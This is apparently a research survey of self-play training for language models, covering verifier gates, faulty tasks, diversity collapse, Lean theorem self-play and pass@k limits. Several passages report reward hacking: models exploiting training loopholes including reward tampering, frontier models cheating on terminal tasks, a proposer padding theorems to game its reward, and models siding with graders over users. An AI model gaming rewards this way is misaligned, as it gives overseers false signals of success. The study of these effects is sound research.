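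With a self-judging solver and no gate, the Python run whose proposer was grounded, meaning it had access to the truth, collapsed in fewer steps than the run with a self-judging proposer. Pu and colleagues call this the Grounded Proposer Paradox. They suggest that a grounded proposer writes cleaner programs, so the solver's attempts converge sooner, but the solver gets no signal about whether they are converging on the right answer.

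This explanation is hard to reconcile with the earlier one, in which agreement was easiest on ambiguous tasks. The evidence for the paradox is also weak. Both Python runs ended near zero, and in the artificial language the grounded proposer's run ended with the higher accuracy, 0.38 versus 0.18.

### Letting some failed tasks through

Real gates let some faulty tasks through, so Pu and colleagues also admitted a random share of the failed tasks into training, using self-judged rewards for both roles. When they admitted 5%, accuracy on new output-prediction problems barely changed, at 0.668 compared with 0.674 for a strict gate, but the gap between the solver's reward and its true accuracy during training rose from 0.16 to 0.44. Accuracy on the new problems was still 0.651 at 20% but fell to 0.004 at 40%.

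The problem took longer to show up in an average over several kinds of test. That average fell below its starting level only at 70%, although by 40% it had already lost nearly all the benefit of training (0.329, compared with 0.619 for a strict gate). A developer who watched only such an average could miss a collapse in the skill the model was practising.

The share of bad tasks in the training pool can be much higher than these percentages. If 90 of every 100 proposed programs are faulty and 5% of those pass the check, 4.5 faulty programs enter the pool alongside the ten good ones, so almost a third of the admitted tasks are faulty.

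A run that switched from a strict gate to a 5% leak after 150 steps reached an accuracy of 0.481 at step 500, compared with 0.686 for the run that kept the strict gate. It also did much worse than the run with a 5% leak from the start, so results may vary a good deal between runs.

A strict gate has limits too, because it can't supply new tasks. Late in training, fewer than 1% of the proposer's outputs entered the pool, mainly because so few matched the solver's level. Learning stalled once the model had used up the stored tasks.

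### How far the result generalises

The artificial language tests whether the collapse depends on quirks of Python. It has 15 operators and two whole-number variables, x and y. For example, MAX(x, MUL(y, y)) gives 4 when x is 3 and y is 2. The gate rejects any expression that fails on any of 25 test inputs, such as DIV(x, y), which fails when y is 0. Every expression that runs has exactly one answer.

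Self-judging solvers again got worse without the gate. Grounded solvers stayed near the untrained model's 0.53, scoring 0.50 and 0.58. With 150 test problems, each score has a standard error of about 0.04, so the difference between 0.58 without a gate and 0.60 with one could be due to chance.

For a grounded solver, it seems essential that each task has one reproducible answer. Python tasks need a gate to ensure this, while the artificial language ensures it by design. For a self-judging solver, the gate was enough in these runs of up to 700 steps, but it may not be elsewhere, since Shafayat and colleagues saw majority-vote training collapse on collected maths problems with known answers. The gate also depends on outside information, because a Python interpreter has to run each program.

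### How often tasks and verifiers are wrong

*X-Coder* (2026) reports a human audit of 150 generated programming tasks. One in ten was poorly defined, 12.7% had a wrong reference solution, and 12.7%, possibly including some of the same tasks, had wrong expected outputs in their tests. Nearly all of the wrong outputs were empty answers, which a simple filter could remove, but there was no similarly easy fix for the wrong solutions.

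*Training Needs Trustworthy Worlds* (2026) audited 720 tasks on simulated websites. Before repairs, 12.4% were impossible even though the system's own verifier had marked them possible. Checking and repair reduced this to 2.3%.

Established benchmarks have faults as well. The table compares the generated tasks with several benchmarks that *Veritas* audited by running candidate solutions.

| Tasks | Fault | Share affected |
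|---|---|---|
| X-Coder's generated programming tasks | Wrong reference solution | 12.7% of 150 |
| Generated website tasks, before repair | Impossible but marked possible | 12.4% of 720 |
| DeepSWE (software changes, hand-written checks) | Full marks for a correct change with one piece removed | 34% of 106 |
| Agents' Last Exam | At least one confirmed defect | 33% of 82 |
| MCP-Atlas (a language model as judge) | Different verdicts on identical input | 14% of 500 |
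| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | Accepts a corrupted output | 9% of 66 |

The audits looked for different faults, so the table can't show whether people or models make better tasks. It does show that tasks written by people can be faulty. *Finding Side-Effect Loopholes in AppWorld and WorkArena Verifiers* (2026) cites another audit in which frontier models, given only the task description, could cheat on 323 of 1,968 terminal tasks (16%).

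When a model writes stricter tests to close loopholes in a task, the new tests can reject correct solutions. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, cites an experiment in which 61.9% of such tests had this defect. Running the tests on a known solution catches this defect. In the same experiment, a loop that ran each repair in an isolated container fixed 9 of 11 exploitable tasks for $3.60. Another useful check, described in the *Beam Model Technical Report*, is to review what agents do on the tasks as well as the tasks themselves.

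### How much error training tolerates

Training can survive a surprising number of random errors. If a verifier accepts a share ρ⁺ of wrong answers and rejects a share ρ⁻ of right ones, a right answer earns 1 − ρ⁻ on average and a wrong one earns ρ⁺. The difference is

J = 1 − ρ⁺ − ρ⁻.

If 10% of wrong answers pass and 20% of right answers fail, J is 0.7. Right answers still earn more on average, so the model learns, but more slowly. At J = 0 the reward contains no information about correctness, and below 0 wrong answers earn more than right ones.

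*Rate or Fate?* (2026) tested this by randomly flipping rewards while training Qwen2.5-3B on about 10,000 Python problems. At J = 0.3, the model solved 16.0% of test problems when most of the errors were correct solutions being rejected, and 14.6% when most were incorrect solutions being accepted. With a perfect verifier, it solved 20.8%.

In another experiment that Gupta and Joshi survey, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 72.0% on a maths test after training with the rewards reversed for 40% of questions, compared with 75.9% after training with correct rewards. But Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when 30% were reversed, so one model's tolerance for faulty rewards is a poor guide to another's.

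Errors that a policy can learn to trigger are far more dangerous. In one set of arithmetic experiments, a model trained with a verifier that also accepted wrong answers containing the word "python" reached an accuracy of only 0.6%, compared with 85.6% with a correct verifier. The model didn't adopt a trick that worked only half the time, because the trick offered too little advantage over answering properly. Loose tests that a model doesn't learn to exploit can also be fairly harmless. In a study of basic Python problems, they inflated the training reward without affecting accuracy on other problems.

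Generated environments are prone to dangerous errors because one bug can affect every problem an environment produces. *Finding Side-Effect Loopholes in AppWorld and WorkArena Verifiers* makes this point about task templates and cites an experiment in which making half of the training verifiers too permissive lowered the model's true ability by 7 points.

A verifier that works now may also fail on a stronger successor. Gupta and Joshi describe a verifier that, without reference answers, rejected 68% of a weak model's wrong answers but only 17% of a stronger model's. That measurement came from outside RL, but it suggests developers should keep testing verifiers on the current policy's answers.

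### What flawed and varied tasks teach

A model that learns one exploit may do badly only on similar tasks, but a general habit of looking for exploits would be more worrying. *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* describes four training games with loopholes, including one that allowed reward tampering and one in which the model evaluated itself. The models often learned to use the loopholes without being told to.

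Training can also spread a habit that the reward function ignores. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) shows this with a simple simulated policy. A trait that never affected the reward became more common when it tended to accompany good actions, and less common when it tended to accompany bad ones. If no action had the trait, training couldn't change its frequency.

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, introduces a mathematical framework for measuring which training pressures spread a trait. It predicts that more varied training, at fixed compute, favours strategies that work across many environments, such as reward-seeking, in which a model reasons about what will earn reward and acts on that. Variety improved results in RLVE, SPADE and Agent World Model, but it could also encourage reward-seeking.

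Compute matters because it limits how much practice each skill gets. Suppose a training run has 1,000 units of practice, split evenly among its environments. A skill that is useful in only one environment gets 100 units if there are 10 environments, but only one unit if there are 1,000. A strategy that transfers perfectly between environments gets all 1,000 units in both cases.

*Physics of RL*, an earlier toy model, finds that enough variety in training can make reward-seeking dominant even if it starts out rare. The result assumes that reward-seeking gives an advantage on average and transfers at least as well as more specific skills. The model also assumes that the two develop independently, which its author considers unrealistic. One reader objected that arithmetic also transfers widely without being reward-seeking. Varied training should therefore also favour the general skills that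 designers want. Faulty verifiers could favour reward-seeking over those skills, because thinking about the grader helps most when the grader rewards something other than doing the task.

Evidence that RL produces reward-seeking is mixed. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) took versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a run without safety training and taught each one that its grader wanted one thing and its users or developers another. Later versions sided more with the grader. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to replicate this with Olmo 3, an open model, and didn't find the effect. Both experiments compared models with different amounts of RL, so they don't test the prediction about variety.

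## Why generated tasks become repetitive or degenerate in long runs

Self-play can stall even when a gate keeps out broken tasks and every remaining task has a correct, checkable answer. In some runs, the proposer keeps generating the same few types of problem, which researchers call diversity collapse, and the solver runs out of new things to learn. In others, the proposer's reward favours needlessly complicated problems, and practising them doesn't help the solver with anything else.

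### How R-Zero's questions came to repeat each other

R-Zero, which writes maths problems in words, reduces the reward for repetition. It groups the questions in a batch by BLEU, a measure of shared wording, and penalises questions in larger groups more. *R-Diverse* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) points out two gaps in this penalty. It only compares questions within one batch, so the proposer can return to questions from earlier rounds. It also compares only wording, so it misses questions that look different but need the same method.

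Three questions from their collection each ask for the smallest positive integer n that meets a set of conditions:

- n is divisible by 3, n + 1 by 4 and n + 2 by 5.
- n is divisible by 5, n + 1 by 7 and n + 2 by 11.
- n is divisible by 3, n + 1 by 5 and n + 2 by 7.

The answers are 3, 20 and 54, but the same method solves all three problems. Other questions were even more alike, including three slightly reworded versions of a problem about counting the arrangements of the letters of "MATHEMATICS" with no two vowels adjacent.

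To measure repetition across rounds, Li and colleagues showed GPT-4o each new question with the three most similar ones from earlier rounds. The share that GPT-4o judged to be duplicates rose from 71% to 84% during R-Zero's run. These levels are probably too high, because Li and colleagues told GPT-4o to count any two problems with the same technique as duplicates and to lean towards "duplicate" when in doubt. Later questions also have more earlier ones to match, which could explain some of the rise but not all of it, since the share for Li and colleagues' own system fell from 59% to 53% under the same test.

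R-Zero's accuracy fell too. With a 4-billion-parameter model, its average on seven maths benchmarks peaked at 49.1 after three rounds and dropped to 42.9 by the fifth, almost back to the untrained model's 42.6. The 8-billion-parameter model's average fell less, from 54.7 to 53.1.

### Remembering old questions and comparing methods

R-Diverse adds a remedy for each gap. The first is a memory of the questions from all earlier rounds. If m is a new question's similarity to its closest match in memory and a is its average similarity to everything there, the proposer loses

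½ × max(0, m − 0.5) + ½ × max(0, a − 0.25).

For example, with m = 0.9 and a = 0.35, the penalty is 0.25, half the most a question can earn for its difficulty. The solver also practises old questions, which make up 30% of its training set, so that it doesn't forget earlier skills.

The second remedy compares solution methods instead of wording. A small coding model translates each question into a Python function, with neutral variable names, that solves it, and another model turns the function into a numerical vector. A puzzle about chickens and rabbits with 35 heads and 94 legs becomes the equations x + y = 35 and 2x + 4y = 94. A puzzle about motorcycles and cars that counts vehicles and wheels gives equations of the same form, so the two puzzles count as near copies.

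| Average on seven maths benchmarks | 4B | 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 42.58 | 49.18 |
| R-Diverse, round 1 | 48.98 | 54.18 |
| Round 2 | 50.07 | 54.70 |
| Round 3 | 50.68 | 55.40 |
| Round 4 | 51.63 | 55.95 |
| Round 5 | 52.59 | 56.46 |

Both remedies contributed. The smaller model reached 49.62 without the memory and 50.50 without the comparison of methods. The questions also kept getting harder. The first-round solver correctly answered 55% of sampled first-round questions, but only 41% of sampled fifth-round questions.

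R-Diverse clearly avoided R-Zero's early decline, but about two-thirds of the gain came in the first round. The solver trained for only 75 steps over five rounds, which is too short a run to show how long the slow rise would continue.

### A collapse that common measures miss

A drop in accuracy may be a late sign of trouble. In *Vocabulary Dropout for Curriculum Diversity in LLM Co-Evolution*, Dineen, RRV and colleagues (2026) tracked several measures of variety while running a version of R-Zero. Nearly all of the deterioration happened between the first and second rounds, but two measures barely moved. These were the overlap in wording between questions and the share of questions far enough from every earlier one to count as new.

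Other measures did reveal the problem. The Vendi score estimates the effective number of different questions in a set, and epiplexity estimates how much a model could learn from the set. Both settled after the second round instead of continuing to change as the solver improved.

The questions had also become too easy. The average share of the solver's answers that matched its most common answer rose from 0.50 to 0.86 for a 4-billion-parameter model and from 0.71 to 0.92 for an 8-billion-parameter one. By the fifth round, 6.4% of the larger model's questions had a share between 0.3 and 0.7, the range that R-Zero trains on. In one fifth-round question, Sarah has five trays that hold 12 cookies each, and the solver must find how many batches she needs to bake 60 cookies.

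Dineen and colleagues attribute the collapse to templates that satisfy the proposer's reward. But questions this easy earn no reward, so the proposer may instead have failed to make its questions harder as the solver improved.

Their remedy, vocabulary dropout, forces the proposer to vary its language. Before each batch, the software blocks a random share of the tokens that the proposer can write, except those it needs for formatting. If "arrange" is blocked, the proposer has to rephrase its question or write a different one. The blocked tokens change with each batch, so the proposer can't use the same template every time.

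After five rounds, the 8-billion-parameter solver averaged 43.8 on six maths benchmarks with a quarter of the tokens blocked, compared with 39.4 without blocking. The untrained model scored 38.9, so training without blocking had added only 0.5 points. These are averages over three runs, taken from the final round rather than the best one.

Blocking 25% of the smaller model's tokens lowered its score from 38.3 to 36.5, while blocking 15% raised it to 39.3. Even without blocking, this model finished 8.2 points above its starting score, so R-Zero doesn't always lose all its gains.

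Blocking made the questions more varied and also gave the solver more good material. In the fifth round with blocking, the larger proposer wrote 325 questions that were both suitably difficult and correctly answered, about twice the 163 it wrote without blocking. Wrong answers remained common in both runs, and only about a third of the proposer's stated answers were correct by the end.

To test the questions separately from the loop, Dineen and colleagues had GPT-5-mini check the answers in the final question sets, then trained a new 4-billion-parameter model on the confirmed questions from each set. The model scored 41.3 when trained on questions written under blocking and 38.2 when trained on the others. Wrong answers can't explain this gap, but a difference in the number of questions might.

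Using a larger proposer made little difference. With an 8-billion-parameter proposer, a 4-billion-parameter solver scored 38.8, compared with 38.3 when both models were small. Adding vocabulary dropout to this pairing made the result worse.

### What happens when variety earns a reward

The proposer can also earn a reward for writing about neglected topics. Mishra (2026) tested this in *Preventing Curriculum Collapse in Self-Evolving Reasoning Systems* with a system called Prism. Before training, Prism sorts about 12,500 existing maths problems into 128 groups by similarity. It then assigns each generated question to the nearest group and keeps a running count of the questions in each one.

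This map of topics shows how narrow R-Zero's questions were. The untrained model wrote questions in 89 of the 128 groups, and R-Zero's trained proposer wrote them in only 65. One group held 951 questions, nearly 50 times the average, and almost all of them asked for the smallest n that makes one polynomial divisible by another.

If v is a group's count divided by the average count, the reward for a question in that group is

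difficulty score × (1 + 5e^(−v)).

A question of ideal difficulty gets a reward of 6 in an unvisited group, about 2.8 in an average one, and just over 1 in a group with five times the average count. The reward multiplies a difficulty term by a novelty term, so a question that is far too easy or too hard gets no reward, however unusual its topic.

Prism's questions covered 107 groups, and its solver beat R-Zero on all seven maths benchmarks after four rounds, by 3.3 to 4.0 points on four of them. Mishra says the R-Zero scores come from a new run under the same conditions. However, five of the seven scores are identical to those in Li and colleagues' table, so the comparison may be less well matched than it appears.

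The result depended on the size of the bonus. The table shows accuracy on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, as the 5 in the formula changes.

| Weight of the variety bonus | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| 0 | 79.12% |
| 1 | 78.32% |
| 3 | 79.80% |
| 5 | 81.02% |
| 8 | 78.80% |

With a bonus weight of 8, accuracy was slightly lower than with no bonus. Mishra attributes this to the proposer starting to favor obscure topics at the expense of good questions. That is plausible, but the standard error on 500 problems is about 1.8 points, so the differences could be due to chance. The evidence that the bonus spread questions across topics is much stronger than the evidence that it improved the solver.

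Covering more topics also doesn't make the individual questions original. Mishra prints five of Prism's questions as examples of variety, and one asks how many ways the letters of "MATHEMATICS" can be arranged with no two vowels adjacent. The same question appeared three times in Li and colleagues' collection. Both projects used Qwen3 models, which may draw on the same familiar exercises whenever they generate questions on this topic.

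### Theorems that are hard for no useful reason

Li, Dineen and Mishra all worked with questions in ordinary language, where faulty answers make the problem worse. In *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance*, Bailey, Wen and colleagues (2026) avoided faulty answers by working in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every proof. They also trained for much longer than earlier projects, going through their target theorems more than 230 times. The proposer still learned to earn rewards without helping the solver.

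The goal was to prove as many as possible of 3,323 fixed theorems, translated by software from problems that range from school to undergraduate maths. The system, Self-Guided Self-Play (SGS), uses three copies of DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B, a model trained to write Lean proofs. They act as the solver, the proposer (here called the Conjecturer) and a judge called the Guide. Each round works as follows:

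1. For every target that the solver has never proved, the Conjecturer writes one simpler theorem that should help with it.
2. The solver attempts each target and each new theorem eight times, and Lean checks the proofs.
3. The Guide scores each new theorem for relevance to its target and for clarity.
4. The solver trains on its correct proofs, leaving out theorems that it proves in more than half of its attempts.
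5. The Conjecturer trains on a reward that multiplies a difficulty score by the Guide's score.

If the solver proves a new theorem in a share s of its attempts, the difficulty score is 1 − s. It is zero if s is 0 or among the highest 30% in the batch. The Guide's score is

relevance + (2 − complexity) + (1 − redundancy).

Relevance is scored from 0 to 5 and complexity from 0 to 4. Redundancy is 1 if the theorem includes unnecessary assumptions. If complexity is 3 or 4, the whole score is zero.

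Bailey and colleagues added the complexity rule because of what happened without it. When they removed the Guide from the reward, the Conjecturer eventually filled its theorems with long lists of alternatives joined by "or". The following theorem is an invented illustration of this pattern:

```lean
theorem padded (a b c : ℝ) (ha : 0 < a) (hb : 0 < b)
    (hc : 0 < c) (h : c < a + b) :
    a * b * c < 0
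    ∨ (a + b) ^ 2 < c ^ 2
    ∨ a * b + b * c + c * a ≤ a ^ 2 + b ^ 2 + c ^ 2
    ∨ a = b + c := sorry
```

The symbol ∨ means "or", so proving any one line is enough, and `sorry` stands for the missing proof. The first two lines are always false under the assumptions, and the last is true only for some numbers. The third is a standard inequality that holds for all real numbers, so the proof doesn't need the assumptions or the other three lines.

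A solver that starts on the wrong line will fail, which lowers the pass rate without making the mathematics deeper. Suppose the solver proves the padded theorem in one attempt out of eight, and a clear, relevant theorem in two out of eight. If the reward depends only on difficulty, the padded theorem earns 0.875 and the clear one earns 0.75. When the Guide also scores them, the padded theorem should get a complexity score of 4 and earn nothing. If the clear theorem scores 4 for relevance and has no faults, it earns 0.75 × 7 = 5.25.

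Without the Guide, the share of new theorems with "or" in the conclusion rose to more than 80%, compared with less than 10% of the targets. Conclusions also grew to nearly ten times as long as those of the targets. The solver had far more provable theorems to train on, but it proved fewer targets than with the Guide. This change began after about four million model outputs, well past the hundredth round, so a shorter experiment would have missed it.

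### How far self-guidance went

Bailey and colleagues fitted a curve to the share of targets that the solver had proved at least once after C outputs:

share = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B).

R₀ is the starting share, and A is the limit the curve approaches. The curve is halfway between the two at C_mid, and B sets how quickly it rises. Across refits to random halves of the data, A typically varied by about 1.1 points.

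SGS had a fitted limit of 67.1%, 7% higher than the limit for the best of three ordinary RL methods. It passed that method's limit in fewer than 80 rounds. In a run of about four million outputs, the ordinary method never proved 1,346 of the theorems. SGS proved nearly 10% of these, though after twice as many outputs.

After 200 rounds, the 7-billion-parameter solver had proved more of the target theorems than a 671-billion-parameter model from the same family did in four attempts at each. But the solver had made about 1,600 attempts at each theorem and trained on its successes, and a theorem counted as proved if the solver had succeeded once, even if it later failed. The target theorems were also the training problems, so the result doesn't show that the smaller model had become the better prover in general.

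Three simpler versions help explain the gain:

- **Without the Guide,** the fitted limit was 65.5%. This is 1.6 points lower, only slightly more than the uncertainty in the fits.
- **With a Conjecturer that never trained,** SGS still beat ordinary RL, but it did worse than without the Guide. The solver soon mastered the kinds of theorem that the fixed Conjecturer wrote.
- **Without the Guide or the targets in the prompt,** the Conjecturer wrote difficult theorems that were no help, and the solver did no better than with ordinary RL.

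Most of the gain therefore came from showing the Conjecturer what the solver had to prove. The Guide added less, although it might add more in longer runs as padded theorems become more common.

The solver's training could also stall the loop. When Bailey and colleagues trained the solver with CISPO, an update rule related to GRPO, its attempts at each theorem became nearly identical. Most theorems then had a pass rate of 0 or 1. The Conjecturer gets no reward for such theorems, so it stopped learning. SGS with CISPO had essentially the same limit as CISPO without any generated theorems.

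### Do the remedies remove the plateau or delay it?

| System | What it adds | Length of test | State at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| R-Diverse | Memory of old questions, compared by method | 5 rounds | Rising by 0.5 to 1 point a round |
| Vocabulary dropout | Random limits on the proposer's wording | 5 rounds | Variety still growing |
| Prism | Counts of questions in 128 topic groups | 4 rounds | Best overall results after 4 rounds |
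| SGS | Unsolved target theorems and a judge | More than 200 rounds | Approaching a fitted limit of 67.1% |

R-Diverse, vocabulary dropout and Prism all aim to prevent repetition, but none has a published run long enough to show that the gains continue. R-Zero improved for three rounds before it declined. A memory or a topic count can only push the proposer away from what it has already written. Neither adds new subject matter, which still has to come from the proposer's own weights.

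Documents bring in new material. Without them, SPADE's model kept rewriting one maze game. SPICE, a 2025 system that writes questions from retrieved documents, averaged slightly higher than R-Zero on Mishra's seven benchmarks (50.6 compared with 49.9), though most of the difference came from one benchmark. A few human-written examples can also help, but Mishra notes that they delay the plateau and bias the questions towards the topics people chose.

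Target problems give the proposer a direction, and SGS provides the strongest evidence that this works over a long run. But SGS needs people to supply the targets, and it writes no new theorems for a target once the solver has proved it. The Guide also depends on people, because Bailey and colleagues wrote its scoring rules after checking the theorems from a long trial run for flaws. A more capable Conjecturer, or one working in a different subject, could pad theorems in ways the rules don't cover. Bailey and colleagues expect that the hardest problems will need a Guide that learns during training which theorems help.

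According to its own fitted curve, SGS would reach a higher plateau and take longer to get there, but it would still leave about a third of the theorems unproved however long it ran. Some of those theorems may be impossible to prove, because the automatic translation into Lean can introduce errors and the filters for removing false theorems relied partly on a language model's judgement.

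## Whether self-made tasks add new abilities or sharpen existing ones

A model that scores higher after practising on its own tasks may have learned to solve problems that were beyond it, or it may have become more reliable at problems it could already solve occasionally. Greater reliability is useful, but a process that improves only reliability has to stop once the model's existing abilities are reliable. Recursive self-improvement would also need new abilities.

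### The argument for a ceiling

A model that writes its own tasks, attempts them and judges the answers receives nothing from outside. In *When Updating Stops Being Learning*, Wang and colleagues turn this observation into a proof. Let P_t be the model's weights after round t, and X the ability it is trying to acquire. The mutual information I(P_t; X) measures how much the weights reveal about X. If the loop makes its training data only from the current weights and random sampling, then

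I(P_{t+1}; X) ≤ I(P_t; X).

According to the data processing inequality, a basic result of information theory, processing data can't add information about what the data describes. For example, a model can write a thousand quiz questions about a village whose founding date it has never seen, but its answers about the date will still be guesses.

The proof applies to R-Zero's majority votes but not to a loop with a Python interpreter or a proof checker, because these supply a signal from outside the model. Even for a closed loop, the proof has little bearing on mathematics, because mutual information doesn't measure the work needed to reach an answer. The rules of arithmetic determine the product of any two 50-digit numbers, so a model that knows the rules already has all the information about the product, but it may still get the multiplication wrong.

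Another version of the argument is that RL can only reinforce answers the model produces, so it can't teach an answer the model never gives. Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *The Invisible Leash*, point out that this isn't a strict barrier. A language model gives every text some probability, unless the sampling settings exclude it. But a correct proof with a probability of one in a trillion is out of reach in practice, so it matters how likely the original model was to find the answer.

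### Counting success over many attempts

Researchers measure this with pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each attempt,

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k.

The table shows an invented test with two problems, A and B, before training and after two possible training runs.

| | Success rate on A | Success rate on B | Average pass@1 | Average pass@100 |
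|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 30% | 5% | 17.5% | 99.7% |
| After training, B unchanged | 90% | 5% | 47.5% | 99.7% |
| After training, B nearly lost | 90% | 0.2% | 45.1% | 59.1% |

Both runs more than double the model's score on a single attempt (pass@1), but neither lets it solve anything new. The second run almost removes an ability, and this loss does not show up in pass@1.

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) reported this pattern in real models. Models trained with RLVR did better than their base models when allowed only a few attempts, but worse when allowed many. Wu and colleagues examined the pattern question by question, with up to 16,384 attempts at each. Their main example was ProRL, a 1.5-billion-parameter model given unusually long RL training.

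| Test | Attempts per question | Before RL | After RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graph colouring | 1 | 12% | 96% |
| Graph colouring | 2,048 | 100% | 100% |
| Counting animals' legs | 1 | 4% | 28% |
| Counting animals' legs | 1,024 | 40% | 30% |
| AIME 2024 | 8,192 | 93.3% | 83.3% |

On 3,404 questions in mathematics, science, coding, logic and general knowledge, a second version of ProRL solved 48 that the starting model never solved, but failed on 175 that the starting model had solved at least once. The other models in the main comparison, with up to 14 billion parameters, also lost more questions than they gained, though the larger ones lost few.

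Part of the starting models' lead may come from guessing. Every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so a program that picks numbers at random has a 99.97% chance of hitting the right one at least once in 8,192 attempts. A model that guesses widely therefore has an advantage at large k over one that keeps returning to the same wrong answer. This is much less of a problem with code and formal proofs, which are hard to get right by chance.

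### Absolute Zero on the same test

Those models had trained with ordinary RLVR. In *Towards Understanding Self-play for LLM Reasoning*, Chae, Alam and Rastogi (2025) applied the test to the 3- and 7-billion-parameter versions of Absolute Zero Reasoner, using two coding benchmarks and AIME. The self-play models did better at small k and the starting models did better at large k. The experiment therefore gives no sign that self-play added abilities, but it doesn't show that self-play removed any either, because the drop at large k wasn't statistically significant. Chae and colleagues suggest that the variety of the self-made tasks helped preserve the model's abilities.

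Chae and colleagues also tracked entropy, the model's uncertainty about the next token. When entropy is low, the model's attempts at a problem are similar, so RL has few differences to learn from. Entropy fell during self-play, as it does in ordinary RLVR, but it fell less in a 3-billion-parameter model that received no updates for its work as proposer. They attribute the smaller drop to fewer updates, since the standard version trains the model in both roles. They report no pass@k results for this version, so it isn't clear whether the higher entropy helped the model solve more problems.

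The proposer wrote harder questions as training went on, but there was no measurable gain at large k. Increasing difficulty is therefore poor evidence of new ability. Larger models and other self-play systems may behave differently.

### When a loop has nothing left to learn

Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, offer an explanation for the ceiling when a model checks its own answers. Suppose a model gets 40% of its answers right. It then reviews them and keeps those it believes are correct, of which 55% are right. Training on the kept answers can teach the model something, and the 15-point difference measures how much. Song and colleagues call this the generation-verification gap. For a generator f and a verifier g,

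gap(f, g) = accuracy of f's answers after filtering by g − accuracy of all f's answers.

"Mind the Gap" (Song et al., 2024) reports experiments in which Qwen1.5 models with 7 to 72 billion parameters repeatedly filtered their own answers to school maths problems and trained on the ones they kept. The gap in accuracy between the filtered answers and the full set fell almost to zero within two or three rounds, about as quickly for large models as for small ones. Over these rounds, the 7-billion-parameter model's pass@k, the chance that at least one of k sampled answers is correct, rose when k was small and fell when k was large.

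The gap also depended on the task. On trivia questions it was below one percentage point for every Qwen2 model tested, since a model that doesn't know a fact can't check it either. On 4×4 Sudoku, Qwen2-72B got 8.8% of its answers right, and filtering added 17.0 points, but the three smaller Qwen2 models gained nothing. A loop that checks answers with code isn't limited by the model's ability to verify them, so these results apply more to self-judging systems than to Absolute Zero.

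Wang and colleagues propose a way to detect when a loop is running out of new material. After each round, they train a small language model on that round's questions and answers, then measure how well it predicts the next round's text. If ℓ(D) is the average negative log-probability per token of a set of text D, the learnable information gain is

C_t = ℓ(D_t) − ℓ(D_{t−1}).

If the old text scores 1.2 and the new text scores 1.5, the gain is 0.3. A gain near zero means the new round resembles the last one. In a 15-round run based on R-Zero, the gain reached zero in round 3, one round before accuracy peaked. The table shows the results on 500 separate maths problems, with eight attempts at each.

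| Round | pass@1 | pass@8 | Different correct solutions per problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 41.6% | 73.8% | 2.7 |
| 4 | 43.0% | 75.4% | 2.6 |
| 8 | 38.3% | 68.6% | 2.1 |
| 15 | 28.9% | 55.6% | 1.4 |

The model lost both variety and reliability in the later rounds. The ceiling proof can't explain this decline because, according to the paper's appendix, the software in this run compared answers with the true ones, which is information from outside the loop.

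A sharp drop in the measure signals that accuracy will soon peak. For six self-improvement methods, the measure fell below a tenth of its first-round value one to four rounds before accuracy peaked. Stopping after two low rounds in a row gave an average accuracy of 46.3%, compared with 39.0% without the rule. But the measure tracks novelty rather than usefulness, so a round of gibberish would score highly because the small model would predict it badly.

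### How computation can add ability

AlphaZero is the standard counterexample to the ceiling argument. The rules of Go and the training algorithm are short, but they produced a large network with superhuman skill. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) argues that information theory doesn't account for what such a system learns because it assumes an observer with unlimited computing power, who could work out every good move from the rules alone.

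Their alternative, epiplexity, describes what an observer with limited computing power can learn from data. It starts from the model, among those the observer can afford to run, that minimises

length of the model + length of the data when encoded with that model.

The first term is the epiplexity, or learnable structure. The second is whatever still looks random to this observer. In Conway's Game of Life, a few rules determine how a grid of cells changes. An observer who can't simulate every cell can still learn that certain shapes travel across the grid, although those shapes aren't written into the rules. Computation has produced structure that the observer can learn. Finzi and colleagues stress that epiplexity doesn't guarantee better performance on any particular task.

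An early language-model example is SECToR, the system in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning is a Policy Improvement Operator* (2023). A model that could add short numbers solved longer additions by working step by step. It then trained to give those answers without the steps, which often enabled it to solve even longer additions.

*Learning to Reason with Curriculum II* (Rajaraman, Huang and colleagues, 2026) shows why this can work. Suppose a task takes 200 steps, and the model gets each step right 90% of the time. It would complete the whole task about once in 1.4 billion attempts, so ordinary RL would almost never find a success to reinforce. But it would get a block of ten steps right about 35% of the time, which is ideal for training. If practice on short blocks raised its accuracy to 99.9% per step, it would complete the whole task about 82% of the time.

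Sharpening existing abilities can therefore also add new ones. Making a short skill reliable can let a model complete a long task that the original model would fail in any realistic number of attempts. Rajaraman and colleagues prove that a learner with a verifier needs a starting model that can solve short blocks of the task, an exponentially weaker requirement than solving the full task. The proof covers deterministic computations in which each step depends only on the current state and the next input. Any stretch of such a problem is itself a valid short problem, but many research problems don't divide so neatly.

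### When the set of provable theorems can keep growing

Chen and Li (2026), in *A Theoretical Framework for Self-Play Theorem Proving Algorithms*, describe conditions under which self-play would improve the prover without limit. They represent theorems as points in an infinite network and connect two theorems if every possible version of the prover has a similar chance of proving either. A conjecturer moves from a known theorem to a neighbouring one, which the prover has a reasonable chance of proving. The prover can therefore find a proof by repeated attempts, have a proof checker confirm it, and train on the result.

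The number of provable theorems grows exponentially if the network is well connected. For simple random steps, any finite set of theorems A must satisfy

κ × (connections leading out of A) ≥ (total connections of the theorems in A)

for some constant κ, and the training error must stay below 1/(2κ²). A chain of theorems fails this condition, because a stretch of any length has only two ways out. A tree in which every theorem has three neighbours satisfies it with κ = 3. The error limit is then about 5.6%, and with an error of 1%, the formula guarantees growth of about 10% per round.

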